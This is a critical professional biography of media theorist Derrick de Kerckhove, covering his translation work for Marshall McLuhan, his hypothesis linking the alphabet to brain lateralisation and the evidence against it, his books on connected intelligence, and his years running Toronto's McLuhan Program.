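# Derrick de Kerckhove: a professional biography

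## Education and work as McLuhan's translator, to 1980

Derrick de Kerckhove, born in Belgium in 1944, is a media scholar and professor emeritus of French at the University of Toronto. He studied under the Canadian media theorist Marshall McLuhan, translated him into French, and from 1983 to 2008 directed the McLuhan Program in Culture and Technology, which carried on McLuhan's work at the university after his death. He later taught in Naples, held a research post in Barcelona and became scientific director of *Media Duemila*, a Rome magazine on digital culture. His career is of interest mostly because he inherited McLuhan's work. McLuhan left many startling remarks but no theory that a successor could simply adopt, and de Kerckhove has spent his working life trying to build on those remarks. The main source for his early years is de Kerckhove himself, speaking decades later.

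McLuhan (1911–1980) was a professor of English who became famous with *The Gutenberg Galaxy* (1962) and *Understanding Media* (1964). The University of Toronto set up the Centre for Culture and Technology in the early 1960s to further his work and, as Cayley explains in *Derrick de Kerckhove*, to keep him in Toronto. McLuhan held that a medium changes the people who use it, whatever they use it for. In March 1969, *Playboy* introduced a long interview with him by summarising his thesis. According to this summary, tribal people lived with their senses in balance, and each new technology upsets that balance by extending some human ability, as the phonetic alphabet did by making the eye dominant. His slogan "the medium is the message" means, for example, that a newspaper's message lies less in its articles than in the habits of people who read newspapers.

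The "global village" is the same idea applied to electricity. De Kerckhove explained the reasoning in *McLuhan Today* (2005), an essay for the Ars Electronica festival. People who can read take control of words and make up their own minds about them. Print spread that ability, and individualism, standard national languages and wars of religion followed. Electric media reverse the process and return people to something like an oral society, but one that spans the planet. McLuhan did not mean the phrase kindly, because villagers pry. He joked that half the world's business was to spy on the other half.

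De Kerckhove was interested in global ideas before he met McLuhan. In *Derrick de Kerckhove (English version)*, an interview for the Spanish magazine Jot Down, he credited three childhood years in India and Pakistan with giving him a "global sensitivity". He had also read the Jesuit thinker Pierre Teilhard de Chardin, who described the noosphere, a layer of thought forming around the earth. McLuhan dismissed this as "science fiction" when de Kerckhove asked him about Teilhard.

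De Kerckhove took the baccalauréat at the École de Sorèze, in the south of France, in 1961–62, and a B.A. at the University of Ottawa in 1963. He then earned an M.A. (1966) and a Ph.D. (1975) at Toronto, according to the Munk School's *Derrick de Kerckhove*, a University of Toronto profile. In 1979 he added a *doctorat de troisième cycle*, a former French research degree shorter than the state doctorate, at Tours. According to the website Edge, he studied French language and literature at Toronto and the sociology of art at Tours. These dates are among the firmest facts about his early life, though both organisations may well have copied them from a curriculum vitae he supplied. His work for McLuhan accounts for a good part of the nine years between the M.A. and the Ph.D.

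### The appointment as translator

De Kerckhove began attending McLuhan's class in 1968. He described it in an interview for a 1995 CD-ROM, *Understanding McLuhan*, which the website Concerned Netizen later put online. He had already heard the critic Northrop Frye and the novelist Robertson Davies, and McLuhan sounded like neither. He told Montaño (2011) he remembered that McLuhan would sometimes open a newspaper at random and ask the class what an item in it had to do with transport, civil liberties or television. De Kerckhove understood almost nothing, but he was convinced that McLuhan was worth the effort. He got a C-minus and returned for a second year because he still didn't understand the material.

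De Kerckhove's promotion to translator also began with a newspaper. In his 1995 account, McLuhan was holding an issue of *Le Monde* or *Le Monde diplomatique* (de Kerckhove gives both names) with a translated interview or article about education. McLuhan handed it to de Kerckhove, the French speaker in the room, and asked how good the translation was. De Kerckhove read it "in fear and trembling", pointed to three places that did not fit what he was beginning to understand of McLuhan's ideas, and suggested alternatives. "Wow, you know my stuff!" said McLuhan, who then told Barrington Nevitt, his collaborator on a book, that de Kerckhove would be their translator from then on.

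In 2011 de Kerckhove gave Montaño a somewhat different account, in which McLuhan asked him to revise a draft translation from end to end and he found two or three doubtful readings. This version has him already doing a translator's job, whereas spotting errors in a printed article is a test for a student. Neither version is dated, but the scene presumably took place before McLuhan and Nevitt published *Take Today* in 1972. Semioticon's *McLuhan Baudrillard Cultural Theory* (2023), a lecture on McLuhan's French readers, lists a possible match for the article, by Pierre Dommergues in *Le Monde* of 9 August 1969. The date would suit a second year of classes, but the listing doesn't identify the article as a translated interview, so the match is a guess.

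McLuhan needed a French translator. He read French competently but spoke it badly, and after appearing on French television in July 1972 he wrote to friends about his "inadequate French". French journalists complained that he was hard to follow in translation, and several of them blamed the French language. They argued that English lets a writer coin words and combine distant ideas abruptly, while French writing favors a classical order. Semioticon rightly treats this as a sweeping claim, but it does describe the problem a French translator of McLuhan faced.

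De Kerckhove fell out with his predecessor, who did not like the appointment "one bit", over whether to translate the letter or the spirit. "The man was a letter translator and I was a spirit translator," de Kerckhove said in 1995, without naming him. Jean Paré is the most likely candidate, since Menrva Books credits him with the French versions of *The Gutenberg Galaxy* in 1967, *Understanding Media* in 1968 and *Counterblast* in 1971, though other people had also translated McLuhan by then. If it was Paré, and if the appointment dates from about 1969, de Kerckhove did not take over immediately, since Paré's *Counterblast* came out about two years later.

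### Translating *From Cliché to Archetype*

The earliest book that carries de Kerckhove's name as translator is *From Cliché to Archetype*, which McLuhan wrote with Wilfred Watson and published in 1970. It was an awkward book to start with, because neither word in the title has its usual meaning. A cliché is any medium so common that people stop noticing it, though it still shapes what they notice. In a passage that The Estate of Marshall McLuhan reproduces, McLuhan calls all media of communication clichés, which numb attention by "sheer pervasiveness". An archetype is an old medium or environment that somebody has retrieved and now quotes, such as a horse-drawn carriage at a modern wedding. Electronic retrieval brings all the old forms back together, so the world becomes "at once junkyard and museum", in a line that Gingko Press' *From Cliché to Archetype* quotes.

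The book's layout was harder to translate than its vocabulary. Kirkus Reviews compared the contents of *From Cliche to Archetype* to the professor's file cabinet and noted that the parts run in strict alphabetical order, with the introduction under I and the table of contents under T. In French, an entry for "eye" would move from E to O, for *œil*, so a translator must either rearrange the book or abandon the alphabetical order. Rearranging it changes the argument, because the book works by putting unlike things side by side. McLuhan was also still rearranging it himself. De Kerckhove told Montaño that McLuhan would telephone at two in the morning, once to say that a quotation from Joyce, with a reference to Flaubert, should move nearer the front.

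De Kerckhove translated the French edition, *Du cliché à l'archétype: la foire du sens* (roughly, "the fair of meaning"), which HMH in Montreal and Mame in Paris published in 1973. The catalogue entry in Open Library's *Du cliché à l'archétype* (2009) includes the note "Traduction de Derrick de Kerckhove". Monoskop's bibliography, *Marshall McLuhan*, lists Flaubert's *Dictionnaire des idées reçues*, a satirical nineteenth-century dictionary of respectable people's clichés, as a companion text to the French edition, but not in its entry for the English one. It is unclear whose idea it was to include Flaubert's text.

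In 1995 de Kerckhove called translating McLuhan "an education to McLuhan that no other way could have given me", and in 2005 he wrote that he had not understood McLuhan until he finished the translation. *McLuhan, art et liberté* (1973), an article he published the same year as the translation and signed Derrick de Kerckhove Varent, gives a fair idea of what he had learned. In it he explained that McLuhan does without analysis. In his account, McLuhan presents effects and leaves out the causes, as the Symbolist poets did, and arranges his conclusions so that they set one another off, much as the surrealists joined two incompatible terms to get a spark. The reader has to look for the phrase that suddenly makes the rest clear.

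If McLuhan's meaning lies in the jump between two sentences, an accurate French translation of each may still lose it. To know which jump to keep, someone has to work out the steps he left out. This is a decent argument for translating the spirit rather than the letter. De Kerckhove does not report the opposing argument, which is that a translator who works out the missing steps may end up translating his own interpretation. With an author as obscure as McLuhan, hardly anyone will be able to tell if this has happened.

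Later biographical notes describe a larger role. Edge describes him as an associate of the Centre from 1972 to 1980 who worked with McLuhan for over ten years as "translator, assistant and co-author". A note in *Derrick de Kerckhove* (de Kerckhove, 2020) uses the same three nouns but dates the collaboration itself to 1972–1980, or eight years in total. The biography accompanying Renaud's 2003 radio interview, *Ce que les réseaux changent dans le partage des savoirs*, has "or" in place of "and".

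De Kerckhove and McLuhan wrote no book together, and it is hard to find anything else that "co-author" could refer to. Monoskop lists many people who wrote books with McLuhan, including Watson, Nevitt and Quentin Fiore, but not de Kerckhove. He appears as the translator of *D'œil à oreille* (1977), a French collection of interviews and articles from 1959 to 1973. The 1973 article contains a short conversation with McLuhan about art, but de Kerckhove signed it alone. "Co-author" may refer to some role in shaping the French editions, or to short joint pieces that Monoskop doesn't list.

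### The thesis on French tragedy

While he was learning McLuhan's ideas, de Kerckhove was failing to write his thesis on the decadence of tragic art in eighteenth-century France. By his 1995 account, he had spent six and a half or seven years on "uselessly boring plays". He told McLuhan that he was going to abandon the doctorate and leave the university. McLuhan replied that he was bored because he did not know what he was looking for, and asked him what tragedy was. De Kerckhove said it was an art form. McLuhan disagreed and said it was a medium that communicated "quid", the abbreviation he wrote in the margins of books for "quest for identity". He explained that the Greeks had invented theatre as a remedy for what the phonetic alphabet had done to their society and psychology.

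The remark depends on McLuhan's view that members of an oral community get their identity from the group. In his view, silent reading disrupts this, because people who read alone begin to build minds of their own and then have to find out who they are. De Kerckhove explained the remark by saying that theatre acts out in public what reading does inside a person. On his account, a reader turns meaningless signs into gestures and scenes, and the stage shows those scenes to everybody, including people who cannot yet read.

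The 1973 article suggests how this would rescue a thesis on bad French plays. In it, de Kerckhove Varent argues that the new individual of the seventeenth century went through a deep crisis of identity, which tragedy recorded in England and France. Corneille's heroes still manage, with immense self-denial, to sacrifice their private interests to family, state and God, but Racine's can no longer resist their passions. By Voltaire's time the crisis is over, and his tragedies depend on chance and ordinary human failings. If tragedy is a remedy, it declined in France because the crisis had passed, and the dullness of the plays becomes evidence for the thesis rather than an obstacle to it.

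An obvious difficulty is that the French had been using an alphabet for many centuries before Corneille. The answer has to be print. In his 2005 essay, de Kerckhove reckoned that the private citizen took over two hundred years to settle down after the printing press, which leaves room for both Corneille and Voltaire. This explanation is neat but, on this evidence, a conjecture. He wanted better evidence himself, and by *Écriture, théâtre et neurologie* (1982) he was looking for it in the human nervous system.

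The writing went fast once he knew what he was looking for. In the Concerned Netizen interview, he said he wrote 400 pages in three and a half months, "a record" for a slow writer. Sixteen years later, he told Montaño it was 450 pages in four months. McLuhan came to the defence and was the only person there besides those the university had appointed to it.

The two figures nearly agree, since both work out at a little over 110 pages a month, and the difference is consistent with rounding from memory. The tone changes more. In the 1995 account, McLuhan notices that de Kerckhove is glum and calls his plan ridiculous. In the 2011 account, McLuhan speaks to him gently in a last five-minute chance to talk, and de Kerckhove half-jokingly describes his own state at the time as suicidal. Both accounts share the same core of the stalled thesis, the remark about the Greeks and the sudden speed of the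 writing.

The dates are harder to reconcile. In 1995 de Kerckhove placed the conversation after his translation of McLuhan's book, which appeared in 1973. Counting seven years of reading from his M.A. in 1966 also gives 1973, and the article of that autumn already describes tragedy as recording a crisis of identity. But if he finished the thesis four months after a conversation in 1973, it is unclear why he did not receive the degree until 1975. Perhaps the university was slow, or the conversation came after the article, in which case he had a good part of the idea before McLuhan suggested it. His accounts also differ on when he turned to the alphabet. He told Renaud that he began working on it around 1972–73, but in the 2011 version he saw that it was the interesting part only when the thesis was done.

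None of this suggests that he made anything up. His account holds up where library catalogues or university profiles allow a check, as with the translation and the degrees. His memories are good evidence that an event happened and of how he later understood it, but poor evidence for dates, quantities and the exact words of a conversation. No second witness to the scenes with McLuhan is on record, though Nevitt, who was supposedly there or on the telephone for one of them, could have confirmed or corrected that account.

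### The quarrel over the individual

De Kerckhove took a great deal from McLuhan, but they argued about how electronic media would affect the individual. McLuhan expected these media to do away with the private individual whom reading had produced. In the early 1960s he foresaw that organisations would gather data on people electronically, and he described the consequence: "The more they know about you, the less you exist." As de Kerckhove recalled in *McLuhan Today*, he kept "thinking (hoping?)" that computers would give people back some of the control they had lost to television. McLuhan thought electricity would hit people like a tidal wave and told him not to bother swimming.

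Both men started from the premise that spoken words control the listener, while readers and writers control written words. McLuhan grouped everything electric with speech, so he thought the computer could only extend the effects of radio and television and add record-keeping. De Kerckhove's hope makes sense if someone at a keyboard is more like a reader than a viewer, because they choose, go back and write. The two positions don't really conflict, since a person can have plenty of choice at a screen and still leave, with each choice, the trail of data that worried McLuhan.

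De Kerckhove did not date these arguments, and what he published at the time was much gloomier than what he remembered. In the 1973 article, de Kerckhove Varent compared the network of information to the sirens who sang to Ulysses, except that nobody has tied us to the mast. He wrote that the individual person was dead. His one hope was that the mass of information might stay incoherent, which would leave people some room to make of it what they liked. He did not mention computers. Either he came to favour them later in the 1970s, or his memory of the quarrel includes some optimism that he acquired afterwards. McLuhan died on 31 December 1980, and according to Cayley, the university then tried to close the Centre.

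## Research and books, from the alphabet to connected intelligence

When de Kerckhove finished his thesis, he felt that he had "just gotten to the edge of the issue" and ought to write another. McLuhan had told him that Greek tragedy was a remedy for the alphabet, but had not explained how an alphabet could upset anybody. De Kerckhove believed him but still wanted proof, which he blamed on his French schooling and Belgian upbringing. He explained in the Concerned Netizen interview that he had decided the only serious way to find out whether the alphabet had changed people's minds was to study the nervous system.

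McLuhan found the search for such connections ridiculous. De Kerckhove guessed that McLuhan would have disliked the research too, because it lacked insight. "What I was doing was plodding," he said. De Kerckhove complained in turn that nobody could disprove much of what McLuhan said. The philosopher Karl Popper held that a scientific claim has to be open to disproof, and an aphorism with any number of interpretations is not. Such aphorisms are also hard to build on, so followers end up "mouthing McLuhan". In the same interview, de Kerckhove said that he did not personally consider this a flaw, and called it an Achilles heel instead. Still, it is fair to judge his own research by whether its claims can be disproved.

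### The essays on Greek theatre

De Kerckhove's research began with ancient Greece. *Intervista a Derrick de Kerckhove* (De Riso, Deriu and colleagues, 2014) mentions at least three essays from 1978 to 1982 in which he connected the birth of theatre in Athens with the psychological effects of the alphabet. From this work he drew what he called "a kind of a law", that an important technology has its first effects in public, where they are extremely obvious, and later affects people inwardly. Greek theatre was his first case, and on this view a novel is theatre that has moved into the reader's head.

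In the 2014 interview he added print as a second case, with Renaissance theatre as its public effect. He also cited Voltaire's view that an art form declines once it has achieved its purpose, which fits what he had written about French tragedy in 1973. But he told De Riso and colleagues that theatre had not played the same role for the internet. That leaves the alphabet and print as his examples from the stage, and he knew the outcome of both before he formulated the law.

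### The alphabet hypothesis

De Kerckhove gave a full account of his theory in *Alphabetic Literacy and Brain Processes* (1986). It begins with a difference between two kinds of alphabet. Phoenician scribes wrote only consonants and left readers to supply the vowels, as most writers of Hebrew and Arabic still do. The root for writing in these languages is K-T-B, which in Arabic can spell *kataba*, "he wrote", or *kutub*, "books", and readers tell which from the rest of the sentence. This is easier than it sounds because in Semitic languages the consonants carry a word's basic meaning and the vowels mostly carry its grammar.

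In Greek, by contrast, vowels help identify a word. Without its *a*, the stem *graph-*, for writing, could just as well be part of *griphos*, a riddle. So when the Greeks borrowed the Phoenician alphabet, around 740 BC by de Kerckhove's dating, they turned some of its letters into vowels. Readers could then sound out a line letter by letter without knowing what it was about, which is why people can read Latin aloud without understanding a word. De Kerckhove calls this way of reading "sequential" and reading without written vowels "contextual".

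The Greeks at first mostly wrote from right to left, like the Phoenicians. In the sixth century BC they began alternating direction with each line, the way an ox ploughs a field, flipping the letters on every other line and leaving no spaces between words. About fifty years later, stonecutters around Athens began to line up their letters in a grid, and most of these inscriptions run from left to right. An Athenian official named Archinos made this direction the rule for public documents in 403/2 BC. De Kerckhove suspected that the brain was behind the change, which scholars had attributed to the scribes' posture, materials or taste, or to chance.

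His argument depends on how the eyes connect to the brain. Each hemisphere first receives what lies on the opposite side of the point a person is looking at. De Kerckhove cited experiments suggesting that the left hemisphere is better at analysing sequences and the right at recognising shapes. When someone reads rightwards, the coming letters are on the right, so the left hemisphere receives them first and can deal with them in order. When someone reads leftwards, the right hemisphere receives them first and can take in the whole group, which helps in guessing the missing vowels. On this theory, each kind of script settled into the direction that suited its readers' most urgent task.

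The last step of the argument goes much further. De Kerckhove supposed that years of reading a full alphabet train people to rely on the left hemisphere for other tasks too, breaking problems into parts and putting the parts in order. He compared the effect to "changing the program of a computer" and saw it in Plato, Descartes and the rise of science. The classicist Eric Havelock had already given Greek vowels as much importance, arguing, as *The Coming Classics Revolution* (2016) relates, that the Greek alphabet made abstract thought and rational inquiry possible. The psychologist Julian Jaynes had tried to include the brain in the explanation, but de Kerckhove thought his speculations too general to explain why the change happened in Greece, and added a mechanism specific to the alphabet.

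He told Renaud that perspective in painting is an example of the result, because it analyses space by the proportions between objects. He said it developed strongly once printing had taught many people to read. But Leon Battista Alberti set out the rules of perspective in 1435, about twenty years before Gutenberg printed his Bible, so printing can at most have helped it spread. The Greeks and Romans had used full alphabets for centuries without developing Alberti's system.

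### The evidence from scripts

The claim about writing direction is easier to test, which is to de Kerckhove's credit. He counted about fifty scripts without vowels and reported that all of them ran leftwards. He wrote that nearly all of the several hundred scripts with vowels ran rightwards from the start or switched to that direction within a century.

The scripts did not all develop independently, which weakens what would otherwise be overwhelming evidence. Most of the fifty descend from one early Semitic alphabet, and a great many of the others descend from Greek or from the Indian script Brahmi, so they may have kept the direction of their ancestors. The first Semitic scribes may themselves have copied the Egyptians, whose everyday handwriting also ran from right to left.

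De Kerckhove himself used custom to explain exceptions to his theory. Japanese kana and Korean Hangul both include vowels, so by his theory they should have run rightwards, but for centuries they did not. He said the Japanese and Koreans were following the Chinese, which is very likely true. But if custom could keep Japanese scribes writing against the predicted direction for a thousand years, it could also keep Hebrew and Arabic scribes writing in the direction they already used, leaving less need for an explanation based on the brain.

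He also missed some exceptions. Ugaritic, a cuneiform alphabet of the second millennium BC, had almost no vowels and normally ran rightwards, which contradicts his statement that no such script ever did. He listed Etruscan among the scripts that turned right once they had vowels, but the Etruscans wrote their vowels and kept writing mostly leftwards for centuries. Yiddish, which uses Hebrew letters, spells out most of its vowels and still runs leftwards. There is still a correlation, but it is much weaker than the one he described.

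### The evidence from the brain

De Kerckhove's best evidence that the brain processes different scripts in different ways came from Japan. The Japanese write with kanji, characters that stand for words or parts of words, and kana, signs that stand for syllables. A brain injury sometimes destroys a patient's ability to read one with little effect on the other, which strongly suggests that the two rely on partly different processes. This doesn't show whether the direction of writing matters, though, because kanji and kana are written together on the same line.

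He also saw an anatomical difficulty, since by his own account the fovea sends information to both hemispheres at once. The fovea is the small area of sharp vision at the centre of the gaze, which people use to read. He replied that reading involves scanning along a line, so any preference would affect eye movements. This is reasonable, but he gave no measurements of eye movements to support it.

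He put the question to specialists in *The Alphabet and the Brain* (1988), which he edited with Charles Lumsden, a sociobiologist in Toronto's Department of Medicine. Its 23 chapters range from the history of writing systems to neuropsychology. The project had begun with Athenian theatre, but he and Lumsden narrowed it to whether full alphabets are written from left to right by chance or for some physiological reason. They presented this as only the first step towards understanding how writing affects thought.

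Several contributors supported parts of the hypothesis. Tzeng and Hung reviewed research on reading and noted that comparisons between writing systems had found differences in people's awareness of speech sounds and in how they solve problems. John Skoyles took a position close to de Kerckhove's in another chapter (Skoyles, 1988). According to Science Frontiers' summary, he argued that the left side of the brain handles phonetic material better, so the Greek vowels shifted language to the left and released abilities there. His argument is a second version of the theory rather than independent evidence for it.

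In his own chapter, de Kerckhove cautiously suggested that the change in reading "may have been responsible" for a reorganisation of the brain's strategies, according to the abstract reposted in *Critical Brain Processes Involved in Deciphering the Greek Alphabet* (NovoScriptorium, 2018). The book's last section is titled "Brain, Lateralization, and Writing: Initial Models", which seems an accurate description.

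Later research supports his general idea that reading changes the brain. MindBlog's *how reading rewires brain* (2010) reproduces the abstract of a brain-imaging study of 63 adults, of whom 10 were illiterate, 22 had learned to read as adults and 31 had learned as children. The National Association of Scholars' *Wired to Read* describes what appears to be the same study and credits it to Stanislas Dehaene and colleagues. Literacy strengthened the response to writing in part of the left hemisphere, where writing also began to compete slightly with faces. It also changed responses to speech, and most of the changes appeared even in people who had learned to read as adults. But the study compared readers with non-readers, and testing de Kerckhove's hypothesis would require comparing readers of different scripts.

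A smaller experiment shows that the division between the hemispheres is less clear-cut than de Kerckhove's argument required. In *Hemispheric Specialization for Reading* (2000), volunteers tapped a finger while they read aloud or silently. Reading disrupted tapping more in the right hand, which the left hemisphere controls, and this suggests that the left hemisphere did more of the work. But reading disrupted both hands to some extent, and the right hemisphere also took an active part.

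Hebrew is an obvious test case because de Kerckhove predicted that its readers would favour the left visual field. Psychologists can check this by briefly flashing a word to one side of the point where a person is looking. Hebrew readers, like English readers, have generally done better with words on the right, which counts against the hypothesis. De Kerckhove could reply, as he wrote in 1986, that both hemispheres always work together and that scripts change only the proportions. He could add that reading a flashed word involves no scanning. To meet Popper's standard, however, he would have to say what proportions or eye movements would prove him wrong, and he did not.

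Some readers nevertheless took the hypothesis for an established result. Walter Ong, a scholar of oral culture, cited it in his widely read *Orality and Literacy* (1982), and a student wrote on UBC Blogs that de Kerckhove had "found" it. De Kerckhove himself felt ignored. In 2003 he told Renaud that people considered his ideas perfectly plausible but that nobody had made a real study of the subject apart from his own books. He named two, *The Alphabet of the Brain* and *The Lateralization of Writing*, but the first is a garbled version of the 1988 volume's title and the second is its subtitle. He added that *Time*, *Nature* and *Scientific American* had never invited him to discuss the subject.

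### *Brainframes* and *The Skin of Culture*

In *Brainframes* (1991), de Kerckhove stopped trying to prove things. He compared his alphabet research to Picasso's Blue Period, when Picasso learned to paint and after which he could paint what he liked. "I don't have anything to prove anymore," de Kerckhove said in the Concerned Netizen interview. He admitted he felt a little silly that the new book quoted McLuhan on every page and so few other people.

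A brainframe is the set of habits of perception and thought that a dominant medium gives its users. According to this theory, someone who grew up with the alphabet tends to divide a problem into parts and take them in order, even when not reading. The book's main idea is that television and computers create brainframes of their own. The idea is interesting, but de Kerckhove treats the alphabet as a proven case, although three years earlier he and Lumsden had claimed only to be taking a first step.

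*The Skin of Culture* (1995) is about psychotechnologies, his word for technologies, such as the telephone, that imitate, extend or amplify the powers of the mind. He told Renata Malta in an interview, published as *Entrevista ou bate papo?* (Malta and Galindo, 2014), that a bicycle is not a psychotechnology because riding it involves no language. He argues that people's psychology changes whenever a new technology carries their language. The body first carried language in speech, then writing let people keep it inside their heads, and electricity has now put it into networks.

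The link with language makes the idea more precise but also narrower. An abacus extends the powers of the mind, so it seems to qualify under the first definition, but it carries no language in the ordinary sense. Malta suggested clothes, which also express something. De Kerckhove liked the question but doubted that clothes were articulate enough to count.

His evidence for the psychological effects of writing was sometimes loose. To show how strange silent reading once was, he told a Maltese audience that people who watched Saint Ambrose read silently were terrified and thought a demon had possessed him. The famous account in Augustine's *Confessions* doesn't mention a demon. Augustine wondered whether Ambrose read silently to save his voice or to avoid explaining the text to bystanders.

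De Kerckhove knew that some people found his work insufficiently scientific, and he told Malta and Galindo that writing in an academic style bored him. A more specific objection is that his work is technologically determinist, meaning it assumes that a technology shapes people regardless of what they do with it. When Malta asked whether the way people use a technology matters, he said it was not such an important question. Yet a little later he explained that he stayed off Twitter and avoided Facebook, where he had 2,500 friends, to protect himself, which could work only if use matters quite a lot.

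The title *The Skin of Culture* recalls what de Kerckhove considered McLuhan's most beautiful line, that in an age of instant communication people wear all of humanity as their skin. De Kerckhove took the line to mean that electronic media extend the sense of touch. He told Montaño in 2011 that people who followed the news from Libya and Japan with anguish were taking part in it in a way never possible before. He hoped this would lead them to demand peace and a fairer distribution of goods.

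### Connected intelligence

By 1995 de Kerckhove thought McLuhan's famous phrase "global village" was out of date. He said in the Concerned Netizen interview that it described television, which puts the same public space in front of everybody. He thought the internet was more like a mind. Looking up information online was like recalling an idea, except that the idea might have come from any of the 13 million people he reckoned were then connected. He called this a "global mind", though he found the term "hokey".

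In *Connected Intelligence* (1997), de Kerckhove used the title term for the thinking that people do together through networks while keeping their separate minds. The book covers three kinds of connection: between people and machines, between pieces of content, and between people. In his abstract for a 2016 conference talk, *Connected Intelligence in* (de Kerckhove, 2016), he wrote that scientists had worked this way since at least the age of encyclopaedias. This is sensible, but it makes the term broad enough to cover most scholarship and many letters.

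*The Architecture of Intelligence* (2000–2001) applied the idea to space. De Kerckhove held that people now live in three environments, the physical world, their own minds and the network, and he wanted architects to connect them. He later made a similar point by adapting Pascal, who wrote that the universe comprehends, or contains, him by space, and that he comprehends it by thought. De Kerckhove, quoted by Montaño, said that both could now happen together, and that anyone who comprehends the world along with him shares his "connective" consciousness.

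He made the remark to explain how he differed from Pierre Lévy, a philosopher whose book on collective intelligence came out in 1994. He compared the difference to the one between Freud and Jung. In his view, Jung invented the collective unconscious but could do nothing with it except produce clichés and great myths, which are useful for studying literature, while Freud helped people to understand the private mind. Connective intelligence, he said, similarly "has real applications" and is not a theory. He pointed to his netbook, which let him work with distant colleagues as if they were in the room.

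The comparison is unfair to Jung, who treated patients for decades, and it doesn't fit Lévy much better. In a passage quoted in *All quotes from Pierre Lévy's*, Lévy defines collective intelligence as an intelligence distributed everywhere and coordinated in real time, with the practical aim of "the effective mobilization of skills". He also denies that it melts individuals into an "indistinguishable magma". Looking back in Intlekt's *artificial intelligence at the service of collective intelligence* (2023), he described the collective intelligence he had in mind as emerging from the bottom up.

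In remarks that Cultural Studies Italy (2009) posted, a speaker who is apparently de Kerckhove also distinguishes connective intelligence from Lévy's collective intelligence by saying that it lets people belong to a group without losing their identity, but Lévy wanted that too. Lévy's book was already about digital networks, so a biographical note in Fondazione CRC's *BIO Derrick* (2022) is not quite right in saying that de Kerckhove updated Lévy's theory for the age of networks.

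The remaining difference is one of emphasis. Lévy was interested in what humanity as a whole might know, while de Kerckhove looked at particular people working on a particular task, which was the idea behind the workshops he ran in Toronto. The distinction is useful, and "connected" is arguably the better word for it, but de Kerckhove did not always keep to it. One of the slides on connective intelligence that accompany his interview with Renaud includes the question of how well "l'intelligence collective" works with students.

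## Director of the McLuhan Program, 1983–2008

De Kerckhove wrote these books while he was running the McLuhan Program or helping to run it. The program replaced McLuhan's Centre for Culture and Technology, which the University of Toronto had closed. McLuhan had a stroke in the summer of 1979, and when it became clear that he could not continue as director, the university decided he should retire, at 68. According to *University of Toronto. McLuhan Program in Culture and Technology*, the University of Toronto Archives' guide to a board member's papers, the closure came about six months before McLuhan died and caused an enormous public outcry.

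The earlier date for the closing is very probably right. York University Libraries list a file titled "Centre for Culture and Technology: Media reaction. 1980", and McLuhan died on the last day of that year, so the press was presumably reacting to something the university did while he was alive. Cayley, in *David Olson*, and The Varsity, a student newspaper, both place the closing after his death.

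The review committee whose report led to the closing also proposed a successor, a McLuhan Program within the School of Graduate Studies to "extend and preserve" McLuhan's work. It would have a board of directors, periodic reviews and university funding. The board began work in 1982, but that spring's salary settlements had left the university in a financial crisis, and the programme almost failed to start.

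De Kerckhove wrote in *McLuhan and the "Toronto School of Communication"* (1989) that reviving the Centre took almost three years of constant pressure. The School of Graduate Studies then gave the new programme $20,000 for one year and ruled out a renewal. The grant was less than a professor's salary and not what the committee had in mind. The board spent much of the next few years looking for outside money and had most success with the Connaught Foundation.

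The committee had already recommended naming the programme after McLuhan, although in 2009 The Varsity credited the name to a "heroic effort" by de Kerckhove. De Kerckhove himself wrote of pressure from inside and outside the university, and did not claim that all of it was his.

### The starting date

The first director of the McLuhan Program was David R. Olson, a psychologist at the Ontario Institute for Studies in Education who worked on literacy, although most biographies, including the one in John Cabot University's *1911-2011*, list de Kerckhove as director from 1983 to 2008. Cariou's (2018) catalogue of Olson's papers, *David Richard Olson fonds*, lists a 1981 position paper on the Centre and the form appointing him director, dated March 1983. That is almost three years after the closing, as de Kerckhove remembered.

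In his *Curriculum Vitae*, Olson (2003) described himself as "Director/Co-director" from 1982 to 1990 in one place and as "Co-Director" for the same years in another. He may have counted from the creation of the board. The wording suggests that he was sole director at first and later shared the job, but he didn't say when the change came or name the other director.

Ion and Bob's *William Irwin Thompson to Marshall McLuhan*, published on a blog, gives a third date, 1986, but no source. In its account, a wealthy Canadian lobbied to replace Olson with the writer William Irwin Thompson, Olson soon resigned, and de Kerckhove became director. Olson can't have left the programme altogether, because he gave a paper in one of its seminars in January 1989. His papers include an undated draft letter about a "Director's resignation", but he addressed it to his own institute, so it may well concern its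 head.

The accounts can be reconciled if the two men shared the post. Olson spent 1983–84 as a fellow at a research centre in Stanford, California, so somebody else probably had to look after the programme almost as soon as it opened. De Kerckhove is the obvious candidate. He could have been acting director or co-director from 1983, or become co-director in 1986, which would explain the blog's date. No appointment form for him has turned up. If Olson's dates are right, de Kerckhove was sole director for at most about 18 of the 25 years, from 1990 to 2008.

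### The "Toronto School"

De Kerckhove thought that McLuhan's colleagues saw him as an oddball, and tried to change this by presenting McLuhan as part of a "Toronto School" with Eric Havelock and the economic historian Harold Innis. Both had also been at Toronto, and had also argued that systems of communication shape minds and societies. De Kerckhove took the name from a mildly unflattering footnote about McLuhan in a 1968 version of a paper by the anthropologist Jack Goody and Ian Watt. He promoted the idea while helping to organise conferences on McLuhan in Venice in 1982, Paris in 1983 and Toronto in 1985.

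At the Toronto conference, de Kerckhove made the school the theme of his opening remarks, with Goody, Olson and Brian Stock, a historian of medieval literacy, sitting beside one another. All three disapproved at once. Stock publicly declined to be a member, and Goody seemed not to remember very clearly why he had written the footnote. De Kerckhove left "not a little mortified", as if caught in an act of corporate self-promotion.

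De Kerckhove's advocacy of a Toronto school involved some self-promotion, and he wrote openly that the university was missing the publicity value of McLuhan's fame. But he also had a scholarly case, which the Oxford historian Oswyn Murray partly accepted in the *Times Literary Supplement* in 1989. Murray thought that Toronto had briefly been the intellectual centre of the world, but that the school was "scarcely indeed a school", since its members worked in different areas and may not have known how much they had in common. De Kerckhove replied that McLuhan had often acknowledged his debts to Innis and Havelock. That is true, but it shows only that McLuhan had learned from their work.

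The name "Toronto School" caught on anyway, and in 2007 the University of Toronto Press published *The Toronto School of Communication Theory*. Olson had disapproved of the idea in 1985, but he contributed a chapter, which his curriculum vitae lists as "Whatever happened to the 'Toronto School'?"

McLuhan's other followers were no easier to unite. De Kerckhove named seven people in Toronto, himself included, who could claim to be heirs of the school, and wrote that putting more than two of them in a room produced "polite hostilities". One of them, Robert K. Logan, was "quite systematically ostracized by the inner sanctum". De Kerckhove blamed academic snobbery and what was at stake, since he expected the theory to compete one day with those of Marx and Freud. He also remarked that each of them seemed to want to be the head of his own school.

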